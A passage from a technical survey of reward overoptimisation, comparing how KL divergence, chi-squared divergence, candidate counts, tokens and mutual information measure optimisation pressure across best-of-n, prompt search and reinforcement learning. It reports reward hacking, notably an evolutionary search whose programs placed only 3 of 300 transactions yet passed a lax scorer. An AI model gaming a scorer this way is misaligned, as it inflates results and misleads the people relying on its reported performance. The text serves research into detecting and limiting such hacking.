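One might expect reinforcement learning to overfit a small training set more than prompt search does, because a model's weights can store far more than a page of instructions. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on the same examples they gave GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, or 160 for each of the 150 training examples in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

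| Task | Training examples | Initial test score | After GRPO | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 150 | 42.33% | 43.33% | 62.33% |
| IFBench | 150 | 36.90% | 35.88% | 38.61% |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 150 | 35.33% | 38.67% | 52.33% |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 111 | 80.82% | 86.66% | 91.85% |
| AIME | 45 | 27.33% | 38.00% | 32.00% |

GRPO lowered the score only on IFBench, by one point, and that test contains new kinds of constraint. Its largest gain came on AIME, which had the fewest training examples. Small training sets evidently did not cause a collapse. GRPO's small gains on HotpotQA and HoVer could come from overfitting or from slow learning, and it is impossible to tell which from test scores alone.

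Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems that included this one. The model soon solved the training problem almost every time, but its test accuracy kept rising long afterwards. Much later, its answers to the training problem filled with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to the test problems stayed readable.

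A large gain from training on one problem does not show that the problem taught the model mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500 from training on one example and 21.4 points from training with random rewards. Uninformative rewards such as random ones often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. In the Qwen models, training seems mainly to have brought out abilities already present. A narrow gap between training and test scores may therefore reflect the initial policy more than reinforcement learning's resistance to overfitting.

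The form of the feedback also affects what each method can memorise. A GEPA rewriting model can copy an answer into the prompt at once, whereas under GRPO the policy has to produce the answer itself before a reward can reinforce it. When all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the reward contributes no gradient. An easy training problem therefore contributes little once the policy has learned it, though occasional mistakes can still produce updates.

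Reinforcement learning also involves selection whenever developers choose among saved versions of the policy. Agrawal and colleagues checked GRPO on the validation set every 20 steps of a 500-step run, which gives 25 versions to compare. On HotpotQA's 300 validation examples, the highest-scoring of 25 equally good versions would score almost 6 points too high if their errors were independent. Successive versions of one policy make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is probably much smaller. It depends on the number of versions and the size of the validation set, and developers cannot determine it from the policy's KL divergence.

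## Measures of optimisation pressure and how far each carries over

Developers can measure optimisation pressure on a proxy by how far the policy moved, how many candidates the search tried, how much compute it used, how much the proxy score rose, or how strongly the final choice depended on random variation in the scores. Some of these measures suit only some optimisers.

| Measure | Best-of-n | Prompt or program search | Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies |
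|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Follows from n, as an upper bound | Needs token probabilities under the old and new prompts | Needs an estimate from rollouts |
| Chi-squared divergence | Follows from n, as an upper bound | Hard to estimate | Hard to estimate |
| Candidate count | n | Counts attempts, not selection | No direct counterpart |
| Rollouts or tokens | Available | Available | Available, but leaves out the cost of weight updates |
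| Proxy score gained | Available | Available | Available |
| Mutual information | At most ln n | Adds up over rounds | Practical only for choices among saved versions |

### KL divergence for a rewritten prompt

A developer could estimate how far a rewritten prompt has moved the policy in four steps:

1. Collect typical inputs and generate a response to each with the new prompt.
2. Record the log-probability of each token in these responses.
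3. Restore the old prompt, feed the model the same responses, and record the log-probabilities again.
4. Subtract the second set from the first, add up the differences over each response, and average over responses.

Suppose the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 under the new prompt and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 under the old one. The response contributes ln 3 + 0 + ln 5 = 2.7 nats. The third step requires the model's probabilities for text supplied by the user, which some commercial providers do not offer. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a measurement for an optimised prompt.

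The resulting divergence could easily be misleading. If the new prompt requires a fixed heading that the old prompt would have produced once in a billion answers, the heading alone adds 20.7 nats, more than the 19.7 nats that best-of-n reaches with a billion candidates. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer also counts, so the divergence can be much larger over whole transcripts than over final answers.

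Optimisation pressure is even harder to measure in program search. The natural baseline is the language model's distribution over first attempts, but each search ends with only one program. Estimating the divergence from that baseline would require knowing how often repeated searches end with each program and how likely the model was to produce it as a first attempt.

### Large proxy gains at almost no KL divergence

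Even an exact KL divergence may not limit the proxy score. This happens when the score has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case, for any target score and any positive KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying below that divergence. They call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart when the true score is no better than the initial policy's.

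The proof uses a policy that shifts a little probability onto responses with very high proxy scores. Suppose all responses have the same true score, and the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. The new policy makes errors above some threshold more common, but keeps the relative frequencies the same among errors above the threshold and among those below it.

| Threshold | Initial frequency of larger errors | New frequency | Gain in average proxy score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
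|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a million | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |

The KL divergence is roughly the new frequency times the logarithm of the ratio of the new frequency to the old one. As the threshold rises, the frequency needed for a given gain falls much faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence shrinks towards zero.

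Best-of-two applied to the same initial policy has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats and raises the average proxy score by 0.3. The policy with a threshold of 1,000 raises it by 15 with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Two optimisers at nearly the same divergence can therefore have gaps that differ by a factor of fifty.

If the true score's own tails are light, however, Mroueh's ceiling applies to it. At 0.0003 nats, the average true score then cannot move by more than about 0.024 standard deviations in either direction.

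The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They worry more about systems that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy that has reached that target can still raise its proxy score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice quality to do so.

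Light-tailed error is much safer than heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues show that if light-tailed error is also independent of the true score, and the true score has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true score grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

One study looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Because ordinary sampling seldom reaches the extremes, the study also used a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the Llama responses, but its probability under the Llama model was only about e^−1340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points on average and have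 a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. Best-of-n needs about 1.7 million candidates to reach that divergence. The search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though a stronger one might find worse strings.

If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the true score is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true score lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses. As the cut-off for the proxy score rises, the average true score above it approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, those with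 true scores near 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

### Chi-squared divergence

In the table of heavy-tailed policies, chi-squared divergence rises from each row to the next while KL divergence falls, because chi-squared divergence gives much more weight than KL divergence to a huge increase in the probability of a rare response. Aminian and colleagues relate chi-squared divergence to coverage, which is whether the initial policy gives enough probability to the responses that the optimised policy favours.

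Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum true gain. Their starting point is the correlation r between proxy and true scores under the initial policy. Measure both scores in standard deviations from their initial averages. The proxy score is then r times the true score, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true score and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average remainder by more than √(1 − r²) × √χ². Therefore

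true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

A developer can maximise this guarantee by training on the proxy score minus a multiple of √χ². *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the multiple as √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A weakly correlated proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty. In tasks with many steps, the divergence compares the two policies using the action frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used in their geometric account.

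The guarantee holds for every optimiser but can be very pessimistic. In the earlier Gaussian example, where half of the winner's proxy score is error, r is 0.71. With ten candidates, the guaranteed true gain is 0.11 and the actual gain is 1.09. With 13 or more candidates, the guarantee is negative, although the true score keeps rising.

Chi-squared divergence can also differ greatly between optimisers that do similar damage. In the stock-phrase example, the trained policy and best-of-n overused the phrase to about the same degree at a KL divergence of 13.6 nats, but their chi-squared divergences were about 120 million and 1.1 million respectively. Harmless changes in wording also raise chi-squared divergence, and an estimate from rollouts can miss the rare responses that contribute most of it.

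### Candidate counts and bits of selection

Best-of-n with 1,024 candidates applies log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of selection, one for each halving of the candidate pool. In nats, this is ln n, which exceeds the value given by the KL formula by slightly less than one nat.

The count loses this meaning when later candidates depend on earlier scores. In the three-edit example, the search that kept every improvement needed under 8 bits to find a program that best-of-n would need about 20 bits to find. The count can also overstate the pressure. If most mutations return near-copies of their parents, a thousand candidates may include only a few real alternatives.

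One could instead measure optimisation pressure by how rare the final proxy score is among samples from the initial policy. A score that one sample in a million reaches would count as about 20 bits, whichever optimiser produced it. The measure therefore also applies to weight updates, but it is only the proxy score on another scale. Nobody can estimate the rarity directly when the score is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

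### Rollouts and tokens

Every optimiser uses computation, so compute is the easiest measure to compare. Studies often match the number of rollouts, as SocioHack did, or the number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal such comparisons can be.

One experiment ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times per task on five tasks, with 200 proposed programs per run. As a control, the same model, GPT-5 mini, independently wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description. Each evolutionary proposal used between 15,600 and 38,600 tokens, while each independent sample used between about 4,100 and 6,000. Evolutionary proposals used more because their prompts include the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. For the same number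 of programs, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens.

Oved and colleagues then divided the best score from evolution by the best score from independent sampling, first with both methods using the same number of programs and then with both using the same number of tokens. The ranges cover the three systems.

| Task | Equal programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
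| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. Its only large lead was on the Heilbronn problem. Matching the number of model calls instead of tokens changed the results little, because one call used between 12,400 and 28,100 tokens.

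The result depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution led by an average of 30% on the other three tasks, and by 53% to 59% on broadcasts. The size of the sampling pool also limited the main comparison to about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. Within that range, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution.

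These ratios were calculated after an audit. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best transaction schedule appeared five times as good as the best independent sample, but the program had placed only 3 of the 300 transactions and the scorer had accepted the schedule. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and required all 300 transactions, the lead fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all exploited the scorer by omitting transactions.

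The exploit also took few programs and tokens to find, so the false ratio was 5.06 whether runs were compared at equal numbers of programs or of tokens. Only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on that task ended with a program that used it. Runs with the same number of proposals could therefore end with a legitimate schedule or a result exaggerated fivefold, depending on whether they happened to find the flaw.

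### Proxy score gained

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the results of best-of-n and reinforcement learning agreed more closely when optimisation was measured by proxy score than by KL divergence. But raw scores from different reward models could not be compared directly. The training labels showed which response had the higher gold score but not by how much, which left the proxies' scores badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled each proxy on a validation set whose labels reflected the size of the difference.

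They also suggest a way to divide the gap. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.5 points per unit of d, and the fitted gold curve for best-of-n has a = 1. The difference of 0.5 points per unit would be regressional Goodhart, and the term with b would account for the later decline. This division requires gold scores, so it can describe a gap but not predict one.

Equal proxy scores can also come from very different behaviour. In the conciseness experiment, evolution strategies and GRPO without a KL penalty reached similar rewards, but GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols and evolution strategies did not.

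A reward model's accuracy might help predict how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. But when Liu and colleagues trained policies against AI judges, the judges' accuracy on existing responses did little to predict how those policies would turn out.

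### Mutual information between the choice and the scores

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use it to bound finite-sample error. If each candidate's measured score has errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chosen candidate's score overstates its long-run average by at most

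σ × √(2I)

on average, where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the full set of measured scores.

For 50 equally good prompts with independent errors, every prompt is equally likely to win and the scores determine the winner. The information is therefore ln 50 = 3.91 nats, which bounds the expected inflation at 2.80 standard errors. The expected inflation itself is 2.25 standard errors. In the earlier case of 24 examples, the bound is about 27 percentage points and the expected inflation is about 22.

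This is the same bound as the earlier one for k prompts, but the information can be far below ln k:

| How a developer chooses among 50 prompts | Information (nats) | Bound (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, all prompts equally good | 3.91 | 2.80 |
| At random from the ten highest scores, all prompts equally good | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Highest score, one prompt good enough to win 95% of the time | 0.39 | 0.89 |
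| Shortest prompt | 0 | 0 |

A developer can estimate the information by repeatedly resampling the development set and recording which prompt wins. Russo and Zou used a similar resampling method on a procedure that selects variables for a regression. The inflation they measured fell as the estimated information fell.

The measure also extends to adaptive search, because the information from successive rounds adds up. If each returned score includes deliberate random noise with the same variance as the sampling error, one score reveals at most ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats. Fifty rounds reveal at most 17.3 nats, for a bound of 5.9 standard errors. With ten times as much noise variance, these limits fall to 2.4 nats and 2.2 standard errors, but each score is less useful to the search. Russo and Zou show that a suitable noise schedule keeps the average error after k adaptive queries at most proportional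 to k^(1/4). Without noise, it can grow with √k. For 10,000 queries, k^(1/4) is 10 and √k is 100.

High information does not always produce inflation. If a developer uses the first prompt's score only to decide which of the other 49 to deploy, the choice may carry ln 49 nats of information, but the chosen prompt's score has no bias if the errors are independent. The bound also applies only to the average. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that mutual information does not provide the high-probability guarantees of differential privacy, a stricter limit on what an analysis can reveal about any one example.

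The bound does not cover misspecification, because misspecification is already part of a prompt's long-run average score. In principle, one could apply the same inequality to the reward model's errors, but a developer who knew those errors could correct them.

### How much true gain the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use related mathematics to connect KL divergence with the amount of data behind a reward model. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so a larger p makes a comparison useful for more prompts. If a developer has M comparisons and keeps the average KL divergence within K, then

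true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof derives two upper bounds on the gain and uses the smaller one. The first comes from a standard inequality involving KL divergence, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), as in Mroueh's result.

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so choosing a response outside that set has no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The policy therefore cannot do better than someone who knows which of these is truly best and can fall back on an average response. The argument that bounded the highest of k noisy scores then gives a ceiling of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

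For M = 300,000, the data limit depends on p as follows:

| p | ln(1 + 2pM) | Highest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ |
| 0.001 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |

More data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, a developer with only 600 comparisons would still have a ceiling of 3.8σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a good design can achieve a gain of the same order. This design compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, or 774 for M = 300,000. The proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, so it covers p = 1 but not p = 0.001, where the product is 0.77.

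The upper bound applies to any optimiser that learns about quality only through these comparisons. It becomes flat once K passes the data limit, but it does not predict when the true score will decline. In the design that achieves the gain, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each true score given the comparisons, so the average proxy and true scores are equal under every policy. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near ln(pM) and warn that a larger K risks overoptimisation, but the theorem does not establish that risk. Developers also cannot measure p directly.

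Their experiments test how the best achievable true score grows with M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. Training used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold score under best-of-n. They repeated the analysis with policy tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty. The table gives R², the share of variation in the peak that the formula a + b√(ln M) explains.

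| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

The fits are close, even though the gold scores were not exactly normal. But a formula in ln M without the square root fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two shapes are hard to tell apart. The fits also let both a and b vary, so they do not test the height of the theoretical ceiling.

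Tilting uses only the 8,192 samples already drawn for each prompt. It involves no weight updates and cannot produce new responses or carry behaviour from one prompt to another. The agreement between the two columns therefore provides no evidence about policy-gradient training, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

### Predicting the gap of a different optimiser

Two earlier examples allow an exact test of whether a measure carries over: the Gaussian one, and the one in which one response in 1,000 is bad but overrated by ten points. The table compares best-of-100 with the ideal policy under a KL penalty whose strength is chosen so that the two policies have the same value on one measure.

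| Policy | Gap with normal errors | Gap with rare, overrated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| Penalised policy with the same KL divergence | 1.90 | 5.93 |
| Penalised policy with the same proxy score | 1.77 | 3.09 |
| Penalised policy with the same chi-squared divergence | 1.40 | 2.22 |

With normal errors, best-of-100 and the penalised policy have the same gap at the same proxy score, and their gaps differ by only 7% at the same KL divergence. When the errors come from rare, overrated responses, the penalised policy's gap is more than six times as large as best-of-100's at the same KL divergence, three times as large at the same proxy score, and more than twice as large at the same chi-squared divergence. Best-of-100 can return an overrated response only when its candidates include one, which happens 10% of the time. The penalised policy doesn't have this limit and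 returns one 59% of the time at the same KL divergence.

The error can also go in either direction. Here the penalised policy overoptimises more than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, whereas the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues overoptimised less. This comparison also leaves out changes in wording and effects across prompts, which actual training would add.

Candidate and token counts don't capture differences in optimisation pressure even between two forms of best-of-100. Soft best-of-100 with β = 0 uses the same candidates and tokens as ordinary best-of-100, but returns a candidate at random. Its gap is 0 with normal errors and 0.01 with rare, overrated responses.

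Mutual information carries over as a bound on finite-sample error because it covers any way of choosing. But the scores in this test come from a fixed proxy and contain no finite-sample error, so the bound is zero while the gaps reach 5.93. The KL ceiling on true gain also holds for both optimisers. Best-of-100 has a KL of 3.6 nats, which puts the ceiling at about 2.7. With rare, overrated responses, best-of-100 achieves a true gain of 2.08, while the penalised policy ends at −0.79.
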